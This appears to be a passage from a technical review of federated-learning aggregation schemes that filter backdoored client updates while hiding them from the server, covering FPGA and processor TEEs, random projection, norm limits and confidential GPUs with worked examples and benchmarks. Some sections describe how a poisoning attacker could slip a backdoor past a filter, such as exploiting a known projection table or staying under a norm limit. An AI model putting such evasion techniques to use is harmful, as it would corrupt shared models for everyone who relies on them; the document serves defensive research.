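ShEF, by Zhao and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of how such a proof works. It is closer to a trust anchor, although Li and colleagues list it among the systems for chips with built-in TEEs. ShEF builds on the small security processor that commercial FPGAs already use to load configuration files, rather than on a processor TEE. It also assumes a stronger attacker than FLAIRS does, one who has physical access to the FPGA, controls the provider's shell and can tamper with any memory outside the chip.

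The chain of trust begins at the factory, where the manufacturer stores an AES key in each chip, adds a private signing key to the chip's firmware, and encrypts the firmware with the AES key. It also publishes the matching public key. When the chip starts, its security processor decrypts the firmware, which computes the fingerprint of a small open-source program called the Security Kernel. The firmware creates a new pair of attestation keys for this program, then uses the chip's private key to sign a certificate containing the fingerprint and the new public key. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can then verify that a genuine chip is running the Security Kernel.

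The circuit's developer then requests a report and includes a random number in the request. The Security Kernel computes the fingerprint of the encrypted configuration file and returns it along with the random number and the certificate, all signed with the attestation key. The developer makes the following checks:

- The manufacturer's public key must match the signature on the certificate, which shows that the chip is genuine.
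- The Security Kernel's fingerprint must be on a public list of approved versions.
- The attestation key must match the signature on the report.
- The random number must be the one in the request, or the operator could be replaying an old report.
- The configuration file's fingerprint must belong to the right circuit.

If everything matches, the developer sends the key for the configuration file over an encrypted connection. The Security Kernel decrypts the file inside the chip and loads the circuit. The developer also gives the data owners (in federated learning, these would be the clients) a key for encrypting their data.

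While the circuit runs, a layer around it called the Shield encrypts and authenticates everything that passes between the circuit and the provider's shell, including data on its way to memory. Zhao and colleagues measured the delay this adds on F1 servers. Adding two long vectors, which takes a lot of reading and hardly any arithmetic, took less than 50% longer with their faster encryption units. One layer of an image-recognition network took 1.20 to 1.35 times as long as without the Shield. A complete small network took 3.20 to 3.83 times as long, or 2.31 times with a different authentication method. The largest Shield in these tests used 11% of the FPGA's logic. FLAME's filter mostly streams long vectors past multipliers, so a well-matched Shield would probably slow it by a factor of about two at most.

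### Starting from the processor's TEE

Zou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Salus*, consider ShEF hard to use in existing clouds. Off-the-shelf FPGAs lack a secret key reserved for attestation, and ShEF requires every circuit developer to act as a certificate authority and take part each time a customer deploys the circuit. Salus starts instead from the TEE that many cloud servers already have on the host processor.

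The developer leaves space in the circuit for a secret. At deployment, a program in the processor's TEE writes a random secret into that space in the configuration file, encrypts the file and passes it to the provider's shell for loading. The FPGA decrypts the file internally, where the shell cannot read it. The program then sends the circuit a challenge that only a circuit containing the secret can answer. Loading a file overwrites every cell in the customer's part of the FPGA, so an attacker cannot keep the secret and replace the circuit around it. A correct answer therefore proves that the whole circuit is genuine.

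Salus combines this check with the processor's own attestation, so a customer can verify both in one exchange of messages. This helps in federated learning, where hundreds of phones may have to verify the same server. In FLAIRS, clients similarly attest a program on the processor that then attests the FPGA. Salus extends this arrangement to cloud machines where the processor and the FPGA are separate chips.

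The test applications ran up to 15.6 times as fast in Salus as in a TEE on the processor. This supports the view that processor TEEs can be too slow for heavy computation, although none of the applications involved federated learning. The shell loads circuits through an internal port that could also let it read them back, so Salus depends on the manufacturer to disable reading but not loading. Klix, Hahn and colleagues have since used the same port on AMD FPGAs to get around cloud providers' safeguards.

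ShEF took 5.1 seconds to go from power-on to a loaded circuit, and Salus took 18.1 seconds to set up. ShEF was timed on a small local board because Amazon does not let outsiders install their own secure start-up process. Neither delay matters much if the same circuit stays in place for hundreds of rounds.

### The circuit

Li and colleagues built FLAIRS on a Xilinx VMK180 evaluation board. They wrote the units in C++ and used high-level synthesis to translate the code into a circuit. The circuit runs at 300 MHz and exchanges data with the board's memory over a 512-bit connection, enough for sixteen 32-bit numbers at a time.

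A program called the **scheduler**, which runs in the processor's TEE, receives the encrypted models, decrypts each one with that client's session key, re-encrypts them all with a single key and stores them in the board's memory. It also attests the configuration file, loads it into the FPGA, starts the circuit and returns the finished model. Li and colleagues do not describe a unit in the circuit that decrypts the stored models, so it is unclear how the circuit can read them.

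The **preprocessor** keeps the global model on the chip and reads the clients' models from memory one after another. It subtracts the global model from each to get that client's update, which it sends straight to the cosine-similarity unit while writing a copy back to memory. It also computes the update's norm.

The **cosine-similarity unit** computes the dot product of each pair of updates, then uses the norms to convert these into cosine distances. It runs in parallel with the preprocessor, so it starts computing the dot products of early updates before the last model has been read from memory.

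The next two units also run in parallel, because neither needs the other's results. The **HDBSCAN unit** uses the distances to find the majority group and labels each client 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected). FLAME looks for only one large group, so Li and colleagues left out the parts of the algorithm it does not need, such as deciding whether two neighbouring dense groups are separate clusters. Unlike private FLAME, which always discards nearly half of the updates, FLAIRS can accept every client when all are honest. The **scaling unit** sorts the norms, picks the median and computes the factor by which to shrink each update.

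Finally, the **aggregation unit** multiplies each accepted update by its factor, averages the results, adds the average to the global model and adds random noise. It has to wait for both the labels and the factors.

Li and colleagues expect that the whole algorithm will not fit on a single FPGA when there are many clients and parameters. They suggest spreading the units over several FPGAs or loading them in turn onto one. Loading them in turn could be slow, because Zhao and colleagues observed that loading a configuration file on an F1 server took about 6.2 seconds, four times as long as FLAIRS takes for 50 CIFAR-10 models.

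### The cascade, worked through for four clients

The circuit's main idea is that its cosine-similarity unit handles pairs of updates in a chain of stages. Each stage stores the first update that reaches it, multiplies every later update by the stored one, and passes the later updates to the next stage.

This example reuses the purple-car attack, now with three honest clients and one attacker. The honest clients send the updates $u_1$ = (0.2, 0.1), $u_2$ = (0.4, −0.1) and $u_3$ = (0.3, 0.0), and the attacker sends $u_4$ = (0.3, −6.0). The preprocessor feeds the updates into the chain in that order.

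| Stage | Stores | Receives next | Dot products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $u_1$ | $u_2$, $u_3$, $u_4$ | $u_1 \cdot u_2$ = 0.07, $u_1 \cdot u_3$ = 0.06, $u_1 \cdot u_4$ = −0.54 |
| 2 | $u_2$ | $u_3$, $u_4$ | $u_2 \cdot u_3$ = 0.12, $u_2 \cdot u_4$ = 0.72 |
| 3 | $u_3$ | $u_4$ | $u_3 \cdot u_4$ = 0.09 |

Stage 1 keeps $u_1$, so the first update to reach stage 2 is $u_2$. By the time $u_4$ has gone through the chain, the three stages have produced all six dot products. Combined with the norms, which are 0.22, 0.41, 0.30 and 6.01, these give cosine distances of 0.24, 0.11 and 0.03 among the honest clients, and of 1.40, 0.71 and 0.95 between the attacker, client 4, and clients 1, 2 and 3. The smallest allowed group has three members, so the HDBSCAN unit accepts clients 1 to 3 and rejects client 4.

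The cascade reads each update only once, so it needs four reads for these four clients. A circuit that fetched both updates for every pair would need 12. A circuit with a single stage could hold one update while the others streamed past, but it would have to repeat this for $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, which takes 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 reads. With 50 clients, the cascade needs 50 reads, the single stage 1,274, and fetching both updates for every pair 2,450. A CIFAR-10 update takes up about 11 MB at 32 bits per number, so the cascade reads about half a gigabyte, compared with about 26 GB when both updates are fetched for every pair.

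It also saves time, because the stages work simultaneously. While stage 1 multiplies $u_4$ by $u_1$, stages 2 and 3 can multiply the entries that have already passed through by $u_2$ and $u_3$. The total number of multiplications is unchanged, but adding a client mainly means streaming one more update through the chain. Li and colleagues therefore describe the running time as proportional to n instead of n².

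This holds only if the chain has at least n − 1 stages for n clients, and each stage has to store an entire update. With two stages instead of three, the first pass in the example would produce every dot product except $u_3 \cdot u_4$. The circuit would have to read $u_3$ and $u_4$ again for a second pass, making six reads in all. FLAIRS does this whenever it runs out of stages, using the copies that the preprocessor wrote back to memory. Li and colleagues do not report how many stages their circuit has. Their measurements suggest that it has too few for large groups, because going from 50 to 100 clients made the distance step take 4.6 times as long instead of twice as long.

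The same design would suit other filtering rules. Li and colleagues say that their approach can run any backdoor defence, although they built only FLAME. Krum is an easy case, as its squared distances follow from numbers that the circuit already computes:

$$\|u_i - u_j\|^2 = \|u_i\|^2 + \|u_j\|^2 - 2\,u_i \cdot u_j$$

For clients 1 and 4, this gives 0.05 + 36.09 + 1.08 = 37.22. A rule based on a different calculation over the updates, such as the median of each parameter, would need a different circuit.

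### Measured running times

Li and colleagues timed FLAIRS on two tasks from the FLAME experiments, the smart-home model (IoT-Traffic) and the CIFAR-10 image model. The first table lists the time in milliseconds for each part of the computation.

| Task | Clients | Norms and cosine distances (ms) | HDBSCAN (ms) | Scaling (ms) | Aggregation (ms) | Data transfer (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
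| IoT-Traffic | 10 | 54 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 16 | 10.7 |
| IoT-Traffic | 50 | 453 | 1.5 | 0.014 | 238 | 11.8 |
| IoT-Traffic | 100 | 2,072 | 11.9 | 0.052 | 939 | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 210 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 41 | 12.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,235 | 1.5 | 0.014 | 263 | 12.3 |

The second table compares the totals with the published times for private FLAME.

| Task | Clients | FLAIRS (s) | Private FLAME (s) | Speed-up |
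|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoT-Traffic | 10 | 0.081 | 108.16 | 1,340× |
| IoT-Traffic | 50 | 0.705 | 269.35 | 382× |
| IoT-Traffic | 100 | 3.035 | 876.96 | 289× |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.263 | 134.93 | 513× |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1.512 | 766.12 | 507× |

All of these times would fit easily into a typical round of training on phones. The comparison may understate the advantage, because the published times for private FLAME probably leave out most of the work of making triples. However, FLAME without privacy protection takes only 2.62 seconds for 50 CIFAR-10 models, so most of the speed-up comes from working on readable numbers.

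The contrast is clearest in clustering, which with 50 clients takes 41.84 seconds in private FLAME and 1.5 milliseconds in FLAIRS, a factor of nearly 28,000. Clustering relies on comparisons, which are slow on secret shares but trivial in an ordinary circuit.

Distances and aggregation take up 87% to 99% of the total. Li and colleagues point out that several FPGAs could share these two steps, and expect m of them to cut the running time by a factor of almost m. This is plausible, since each FPGA could take a slice of every update and compute its part of each dot product, leaving only short sums to combine. But they tested only one FPGA, and reported no times for CIFAR-10 with 100 clients or for the 20-million-parameter Reddit model.

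The totals cover the circuit's work and the transfer of data between the host program and the board's memory. They do not include attestation, the clients' uploads, or the scheduler's work of decrypting and re-encrypting every model, which it repeats each round. For 50 CIFAR-10 models, that means decrypting and re-encrypting about 540 MB, which a modern processor with built-in AES instructions could probably do in about a second. This would be a noticeable addition to 1.5 seconds but a negligible one to 766 seconds.

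The transfer times hardly change between 10 small models and 50 larger ones, although the amount of data grows from about 20 MB to 540 MB. Moving 540 MB in 12.3 milliseconds would require a bandwidth of 44 GB per second. One possible explanation is that the processor and the FPGA on this board share memory, so the host program passes on most of the data without copying it. A cloud server usually connects to its FPGA through a separate link, so transferring the models would take longer there.

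### FPGA work since FLAIRS

No FPGA design published between 2024 and late 2026 appears to follow FLAIRS in both filtering updates and hiding them from the server. Hardware research on private federated learning has mostly aimed to speed up encryption. *FedBit* (2025) uses an FPGA on the client's side to accelerate fully homomorphic encryption, and *FedNIC* (Choi, Patel and colleagues, 2024) moves homomorphic encryption to a programmable network card. These systems hide clients' updates from the server but do not check them for backdoors. *Lancelot* (2024) combines filtering with privacy, but it runs Krum and similar rules on encrypted updates instead of decrypting them inside trusted hardware.

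## The case for cheaper protocols

Private FLAME spends most of its time multiplying secret-shared numbers, so a protocol with fewer multiplications would run faster on the same servers. ABBR, a protocol by Zhang and colleagues, needs fewer because it shortens the updates before comparing them. It runs FLAME on ResNet-18 with 32 clients in 133 seconds per round instead of 14,840, without special hardware. Other protocols only check the size of each update, which takes even less work but lets more backdoors through.

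### Shortening the updates

ABBR uses random projection, which turns a long vector into a short one while roughly preserving distances. The two servers agree on a random seed and use it to generate the same table of +1s and −1s, with k columns and one row for each of the d entries in an update. To get the first number of the shortened update, they add up the update's entries, flipping the sign of each entry that has a −1 in the first column. They repeat this with the other columns to get the remaining numbers.

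Each server can apply the projection to its own secret shares without sending any messages, because the projection only adds and subtracts. A projection fitted to the updates, such as principal component analysis, would reveal something about them, so it would have to stay secret. Multiplying by a secret table could take more work than the shorter vectors save.

Suppose three clients send the four-parameter updates (2, 0, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1, −20), and the third client is malicious. The table has two columns, (+, +, −, +) and (+, −, +, +). Client 1's update becomes (2 + 0 − 1 + 1, 2 − 0 + 1 + 1), or (2, 4). If the original update is split into shares modulo 100, server A might hold (71, 40, 15, 88) and server B (31, 60, 86, 13). For the first number of (2, 4), A gets 71 + 40 − 15 + 88 = 184, which is 84 modulo 100, and B gets 31 + 60 − 86 + 13 = 18. These add up to 102, which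 is 2 modulo 100.

The other two updates become (2, 0) and (−19, −17). The sum of the squared differences between two shortened updates, divided by k (here 2), estimates the squared distance between the originals.

| Clients | True squared distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 and 3 | 441 | 441 |
| 2 and 3 | 405 | 365 |

The malicious update still stands out. The estimates work because squaring a sum of signed differences gives the squared differences plus cross terms, and the random signs make the cross terms average to zero. More columns bring the estimates closer to the true distances.

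Zhang and colleagues choose the number of columns with a known bound:

$$k \ge \left\lceil \frac{4 + 2\eta}{\varepsilon^2 - \varepsilon^3}\,\ln n \right\rceil$$

Here ε is the relative error allowed in a squared distance, and a larger η makes errors above that limit rarer. They set ε to 0.1 and η to 1, and use k = 2,332 for 32 clients. Their values fit the formula for n + 1 vectors, probably because the servers shorten the global model too. The bound does not depend on the size of the model, so the number of secure multiplications falls from the order of n²d to n² log n. For ResNet-18 and 32 clients, computing the distances takes about 1.16 million multiplications (496 × 2,332) instead of 5.5 billion.

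The servers use the shortened updates only for filtering and measuring lengths, and they average the accepted updates at full size. Before averaging, ABBR clips every accepted update longer than the median to the length of the shortest update, while FLAME clips it only to the median. The servers see the factor by which they shrink each update, so they can scale their shares without further secure multiplications. Zhang and colleagues say the protocol could hide these factors and still be much faster than the unreduced version.

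### What ABBR saves

The table shows the running times for FLAME on ResNet-18.

| Clients | k | Unreduced, total (s) | ABBR, setup (s) | ABBR, online (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,465 | 1,082 | 23 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 1,889 | 3,884 | 54 | 2.8 |
| 32 | 2,332 | 14,840 | 126 | 7.1 |
| 64 | 2,783 | over 30,000 | 326 | 23 |
| 128 | 3,240 | over 30,000 | 873 | 88 |

With 32 clients, ABBR is about 110 times faster. Setup traffic falls from 17,039 GB to 3.54 GB, almost exactly what 1.16 million triples should take at 3,072 bytes each. Online traffic falls from 178 GB to 0.2 GB, most of which is probably the servers exchanging their shares of the finished model. A 1 Gbit/s connection could carry ABBR's setup and online traffic in about half a minute, so the two servers would not need to be in the same building.

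Setup traffic fell by a factor of about 4,800, but setup time fell by a factor of only 84, probably because the projection itself takes about 820 billion additions and subtractions on each server. With 32 clients, setup takes 18 seconds for a network with 266,000 parameters, 43 seconds for one with 2.8 million and 126 seconds for ResNet-18, although all three need the same number of multiplications to compute the distances.

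If the setup times include the projection, the servers cannot finish this phase before the clients' shares arrive, so the delay at the end of a round would be closer to two minutes than to seven seconds. A GPU might shorten that delay, since the projection is ordinary arithmetic on numbers that look random.

With 128 phones as clients, 16 minutes would fit into only the longest typical rounds. Organisations would gain more, since 1,000 rounds with 32 of them would add about 37 hours instead of 172 days. For ten organisations training a billion-parameter model, the projection would take a little over half an hour per round at the same speed, while unreduced filtering would take about a day and a half.

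FLAIRS is still much faster than ABBR. It aggregates 50 CIFAR-10 models in 1.5 seconds, while ABBR, with a model of about the same size, takes 48 seconds for 32 clients and 151 seconds for 64. The difference matters for a service that trains in short rounds, but little for hospitals that train once a year.

### What the shortening loses

The bound on k covers each pair of clients separately. With 32 clients and these settings, each cosine distance has up to a 2.2% chance of exceeding the error limit, so about 11 of the 496 pairs could exceed it. At k = 2,332, the typical error in a cosine distance is at most about 0.02, far below the limit, so the projection mainly affects updates near the edge of the accepted group.

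In a CIFAR-10 test with ten clients per round and no attackers, the model's accuracy was 77.9% with FLAME and 75.4% with ABBR. Raising k from 1,599 to 3,084 increased ABBR's accuracy to 76.9%. This roughly doubles the work of projecting and comparing updates, which is acceptable given how much ABBR saves. Some of the remaining loss may come from the harsher clipping, which a larger k does not change. With most other rules and datasets, accuracy fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

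When a fifth of the clients were malicious, backdoors succeeded at most 4% of the time with either version of FLAME. Zhang and colleagues ran these tests without the cryptography to save time. They also tested two attackers who knew the filtering rule and all the honest updates, but these attackers aimed to ruin the model's general accuracy rather than plant a backdoor.

An attacker who knew the random table could hide a backdoor from the filter completely. In the example, adding (−10, 0, 0, 10) to client 1's update leaves its shortened version at (2, 4), because the first and last entries cancel in both columns. ABBR prevents this by choosing the seed after the clients submit their updates. Servers could save time by projecting early updates while waiting for late ones, but a dishonest server could then leak the seed to a client that had not yet submitted.

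Random projection suits any rule that compares whole updates, but not rules that examine each parameter separately, such as taking the median of each one, because projection mixes the parameters.

Qin, Yang and Tang (2025) published a similar scheme, in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, three months before ABBR, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the first use of this idea to speed up private filtering. The earlier scheme combines random projection with homomorphic encryption to run FLTrust, a rule that compares each update with one that a server computes from a small, trusted dataset. Projection cut the computation by a factor of 25 to 35 and the traffic by a factor of 17. FLTrust needs only n comparisons instead of n(n − 1)/2, but the server has to find clean data that resembles the clients' own, which could be difficult for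 private messages or medical records.

### Checking one update at a time

A simpler rule rejects any update whose norm exceeds a limit. This takes d multiplications per client, so with 50 clients it needs about 1/25 as many multiplications as computing pairwise distances. It stops the original purple-car attack, in which the malicious update is more than ten times as long as either honest one.

Checking updates separately also makes the triples much cheaper. Rathee, Shen and colleagues, in *ELSA* (2023), let each client supply the random numbers that the two servers need to check its update. This is safe for privacy because the client already knows what those numbers hide. To square a hidden number x, the servers need shares of a random number a and of its square. They reveal e = x − a and compute

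$$x^2 = a^2 + 2ea + e^2$$

With x = 4 and a = 9, e is −5 and the result is 81 − 90 + 25 = 16. If a malicious client supplied 70 instead of 81, the servers would get 5, and the client's update would look shorter than it is. ELSA therefore requires two such pairs for every parameter. The servers use up one pair to test the other, with a random multiplier the client cannot choose.

The client also sends each parameter as a fixed number of secret-shared bits, which caps the parameter's size. Without a cap, large values could wrap around. In arithmetic modulo 100, for example, the square of 10 is 0, so an update full of 10s would appear to have zero length.

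ELSA keeps updates private as long as one of the two servers is honest, even if the other cheats and colludes with malicious clients. Each client knows its update and the random numbers, so it can work out every message that the servers should exchange while checking the update. It sends the servers a short fingerprint of those messages. If the fingerprint does not match the messages the honest server sees, that server stops processing the update. This protection adds 7–25% to the running time. A cheating server can still alter the sum or let a bad update through, so the result may be wrong.

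With 48 clients and a model of 273,000 parameters, a round took 7.3 seconds. The servers were in Ohio and Virginia, a more realistic arrangement than the local network in the private FLAME tests. This speed requires large uploads from the clients. At 32 bits per parameter, each client sends 258 MB for a model with 500,000 parameters, and would have to send over 5 GB for ResNet-18. A client with a slow connection can let the servers generate the random numbers, but this gives the servers more work.

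The same shortcut does not work for pairwise filtering. The messages for comparing clients 1 and 2 depend on both updates, so neither client can predict them. If client 1 supplied the random numbers for the comparison, it would also know the mask that hides client 2's update, and a server that colluded with client 1 could remove the mask.

### Catching a server that changes the result

*AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of protocol so that a cheating server cannot change the result unnoticed. It gives every secret-shared number a tag, which is the number multiplied by a secret key. With a key of 7, the number 4 has the tag 28. A server that changes the 4 to a 5 must also change the tag to 35, which it cannot do without knowing the key. If a number and its tag do not match, the honest server aborts the round. AlphaFL also calculates its norm limit from the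 clients' updates in each round, and hides from the servers both the limit and which updates exceed it.

The faster version of AlphaFL takes 25–79% longer than ELSA. With ten clients and 100,000 parameters, for example, it takes 1.9 seconds and ELSA takes 1.42. But every client learns the key in this version, so a server that colludes with a client could forge the tags. A second version withstands such collusion but takes 28.67 seconds for the same task. With 40 clients and 300,000 parameters, it takes 338 seconds, compared with 12 for ELSA.

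These AlphaFL times leave out preprocessing, in which the servers create random material before the updates arrive. The servers need 32 shared random bits for every parameter of every client, while ELSA's clients supply most of the equivalent material themselves. The full difference in server work is therefore probably larger than 25–79%.

### Proofs from the clients

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client show that its hidden update obeys a rule without revealing anything else about it. RoFL uses such proofs to enforce norm limits with a single server, so clients do not have to rely on two servers staying independent, but the proofs are slow to produce. RoFL's published time for 48 clients and 273,000 parameters is 2,229 seconds, about 300 times as long as ELSA takes. When Jiang and colleagues ran RoFL with four clients and more precise numbers, a round took 14,107 seconds. Most of that time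 went to generating proofs on the client, and few phones could take part in a round that lasts nearly four hours.

*DSFL* (2025) similarly finds that zero-knowledge checks add substantial computation in PVD-FL, a system without a central server. ByzSFL (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs for more than norm limits. Each client calculates the weight its own update should receive in the average and proves that it did so correctly. The servers therefore don't have to calculate the weights on hidden data, but the clients still have to generate proofs.

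### What a norm limit misses

A norm limit ignores the direction of an update. Suppose the attacker in the purple-car example sends (0.0, −0.4) instead, with the same three honest clients. This update has a norm of 0.40, and the longest honest update has a norm of 0.41, so any limit that accepts the longest honest update also accepts the malicious one. FLAME would reject the malicious update because its cosine distances from the honest updates are 1.45, 0.76 and 1.00, while the honest updates are within 0.24 of one another.

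The limit does slow the attacker down. This update moves the colour parameter by only −0.1, which is too little to change any labels, so the attacker has to keep submitting similar updates and hope that honest training does not undo them. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that this can work for backdoors triggered by rare inputs, which few honest clients have in their data. Such backdoors can last a long time despite norm limits, and a strong attacker can maintain them by periodically weakening the attack.

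Rathee and colleagues defend norm limits by citing research that found them effective against many sophisticated attacks under realistic conditions, but they acknowledge that no defence stops every attack. A norm limit is therefore a reasonable choice when attackers control few clients and rarely get to take part. It is still a weaker defence than FLAME's combination of filtering and clipping, so ELSA's speed does not show that FLAME can run privately in a few seconds.

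### Comparing updates behind a shared mask

*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep pairwise comparisons while doing most of the work on unencrypted numbers. Each client encrypts its update with homomorphic encryption, multiplies it by a secret random number r that is the same for all clients in that round, and sends each server a different part. The servers compute squared differences between the encrypted updates and decrypt the results together. Decryption requires every server, so one honest server can block an attempt to decrypt a client's update.

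The decrypted distances are all r² times too large, but their order is unchanged. If the true squared distances are 6, 405 and 441 and r is 3, the servers get 54, 3,645 and 3,969. They can sort these directly, which avoids the slow comparisons on secret shares. The same method supports Krum and rules that sort the values of each parameter. Kasyap and colleagues say it could also support FLAME, but they did not build that version.

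Using the same mask for everyone creates a weakness. A malicious client knows its own update, so a colluding server could work out r by comparing the masked and unmasked values. Kasyap and colleagues therefore add a random number to each masked result, small enough to keep the results in the same order.

They report running times up to 10 times shorter than ELSA's and 100 times shorter than those of Prio, an older two-server system, when the defence is a simple cap on the size of each parameter. With 50 clients and 500,000 parameters, the server's work took 1.01 seconds, compared with 11.2 for ELSA and 102.9 for Prio. The figures for ELSA and Prio are identical to those in the ELSA paper, so the systems were apparently timed on different machines. Pairwise filtering with Krum took much longer, needing over 100 seconds and 13 GB of traffic for 100 clients and only 100,000 parameters. If the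 time grows in proportion to model size, ResNet-18 would take about three hours.

PRoVeFL also lets the servers check each other's calculations. For every parameter u, the client publishes $g^u$, where g is a public element of a mathematical group in which recovering the exponent is normally infeasible. However, this hides u only if u has an enormous number of possible values. A parameter rounded to 32 bits has about four billion, which a computer can search quickly. An unchanged parameter is even easier to spot, because its u is 0 and $g^0$ is always 1. In a phone keyboard, seeing which parameters are unchanged could be enough to reveal which words someone had typed.

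The checks also take a lot of computation. For Krum, the protocol requires one check per parameter for every pair of clients, or 495 million for 100 clients and 100,000 parameters. Kasyap and colleagues count the operations per parameter, describe the total as independent of the number of clients, and don't report its running time. At about a millisecond per check, their machine with 112 logical processors would need over an hour to run them all. Leaving out the published values and the checks would remove both problems, but each server would then have to trust the others to calculate correctly, as in ABBR.

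## The case for ordinary confidential computers

A TEE on a standard processor also lets a program filter readable updates without revealing them to the server's operator, and it needs no custom circuit. Li and colleagues rejected this option as too slow in 2023, when TEEs had very little protected memory. Newer TEEs protect a whole virtual machine and slow federated training only modestly. The harder problem is that the operator still controls which messages reach the TEE. A system designed to limit this control took about twice as long to train a model as a single TEE did.

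### Why early processor TEEs struggled

Li and colleagues attribute the slowness to limited computing capacity but give no measurements. Slow arithmetic is an unlikely cause, because a program in a processor TEE runs on the same cores as any other program. Memory is a more likely one. Intel SGX, the best-known TEE of that period, protects a single application by keeping its code and data in an encrypted region of memory called an enclave. *OLIVE* (Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) reports that applications on most machines could use only about 96 MB of this memory. A program that needs more runs much more slowly, because it has to keep moving data in and out, and the processor encrypts and checks the data each time.

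Only eight CIFAR-10 updates fit into 96 MB, so a program that fetched both updates for every pair would constantly move data in and out of the enclave. The program can avoid most of this traffic because a dot product is a sum over parameters. It can load the first 400,000 parameters of all 50 updates (80 MB), add their contribution to each of the 1,225 dot products, and then load the next 400,000. After seven slices, it has every distance and has loaded each update only once.

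Researchers have built filters within these limits. *Voltran* (2024) describes SEAR, which filters out malicious updates inside SGX and offers several ways of storing data to cope with SGX's small memory.

SGX has another weakness, which more memory would not fix. The operator cannot read the data in an enclave but may be able to observe which memory locations the program uses. Kato and colleagues studied this leak when clients save bandwidth by sending only the largest entries of their updates, each with its position. As the program adds these entries to the model, the memory locations it uses show which positions each client sent. In a test with the CIFAR-100 image dataset, each client held pictures from 2 of the 100 classes and sent 1.25% of its entries. The positions alone revealed the client's classes with about 90% accuracy or more.

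Their system, OLIVE, prevents this by accessing memory in an order that does not depend on the data. OLIVE takes only a few seconds for a million parameters and is more than ten times as fast as a general-purpose method of hiding memory access. The problem is smaller for FLAME, whose clients send every parameter, so the program can go through all updates in the same order. But if the program skipped rejected updates when averaging, the operator could see which clients it had rejected. Multiplying those updates by zero instead would hide this.

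### Protecting the whole virtual machine

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine from the computer that hosts it. Existing programs can run inside unchanged and use all of the virtual machine's memory. But clients have to trust more software, because the protected area includes the operating system and every other program in the virtual machine.

*A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (Casella, 2025) measured the overhead of TDX on four servers, one aggregating and three acting as clients. Each run trained an image network, either ResNet-18 or the smaller MobileNetV3-Small (1.5 million parameters), for 100 rounds. Casella compared the results with earlier SGX tests of the same tasks on older servers. The protected runs in the table also use TLS, the standard encryption for network connections.

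| Model and dataset | TDX servers, unprotected (min) | TDX servers, protected (min) | Ratio | SGX servers, unprotected (min) | SGX servers, protected (min) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 60 | 68 | 1.13 | 115 | 222 | 1.93 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 70 | 86 | 1.23 | 121 | 233 | 1.93 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 60 | 75 | 1.25 | 114 | 239 | 2.10 |
| MobileNetV3-Small, MNIST | 53 | 78 | 1.47 | 100 | 173 | 1.73 |
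| MobileNetV3-Small, CIFAR-10 | 57 | 71 | 1.25 | 98 | 157 | 1.60 |
| MobileNetV3-Small, CIFAR-100 | 58 | 72 | 1.24 | 89 | 175 | 1.97 |

Much of the SGX overhead came from Gramine, software that lets ordinary programs run in an enclave. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Gramine alone increased training time from 121 to 213 minutes, and turning on the enclave added only 3 more. Training ResNet-18 needs far more than 96 MB of memory, so the old limit evidently no longer mattered on these servers.

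These figures are only a rough guide to how fast FLAME would run, because they cover the whole of training, most of which happens on the clients, and because the aggregator only averaged three models without filtering them. If TDX slowed plain FLAME by the same factor of 1.5, 50 CIFAR-10 models would take about 4 seconds instead of 2.6. The largest published case, 100 clients with the 20-million-parameter Reddit model, would take a little over six minutes instead of 252 seconds, while private FLAME needs six hours.

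MobileNetV3-Small had about twice the TDX overhead of ResNet-18, although it has far fewer parameters. Casella suggests that the unusual type of convolution in MobileNetV3-Small may run poorly under TDX. The higher overhead may also arise because the training software requests the model one layer at a time, and MobileNetV3-Small has about 210 layers while ResNet-18 has 68. If that is the reason, an aggregator that receives each update as a single file should have less overhead.

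### Confidential GPUs

A confidential GPU extends the protected area from the processor to the graphics chip. The processor still needs its own TEE, and it encrypts everything it exchanges with the GPU. NVIDIA introduced the feature with its H100. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs, while the next generation encrypts both.

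Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested that next generation on a server with TDX and eight B200 GPUs, comparing the same machine with and without protection. Well-configured language models generated text about 1–3% more slowly with protection. With standard software on one GPU, the slowdown was 34–39%, because the GPU had to wait at every step while the processor copied back the latest output. Patches that moved this copying into the background reduced that slowdown to under 1%. Training on eight GPUs took 11–13% longer at the usual 16-bit precision. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but they also report the poor results and explain their causes.

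They did not test federated aggregation, but their measurements suggest that it would run well. Protection hardly slows arithmetic on the GPU, and all of FLAME's dot products can be computed as one large matrix multiplication, which suits GPUs well. Data moved to the GPU at 3.5 to 10 GB per second in different tests, compared with 51.6 GB per second without protection. Even at 3.5 GB per second, 50 CIFAR-10 updates would arrive in about 0.15 seconds and 100 Reddit updates, totalling 8 GB, in 2.3 seconds.

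Those 8 GB would fit easily in the 183 GB of usable memory on one B200, so the server would not need to exchange data between protected GPUs, which can be slow. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that protected training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average as unprotected training. For GPT-2-XL, a language model, it took 41.6 times as long, or about three times as long after they combined many small exchanges into fewer large ones. NVIDIA had not yet released the software for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption routines to imitate it. Asad and Grunseid's figures are a better guide to current hardware because they used NVIDIA's built-in encryption, which slowed the combined exchanges between GPUs by only about 10%.

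### Deployed systems

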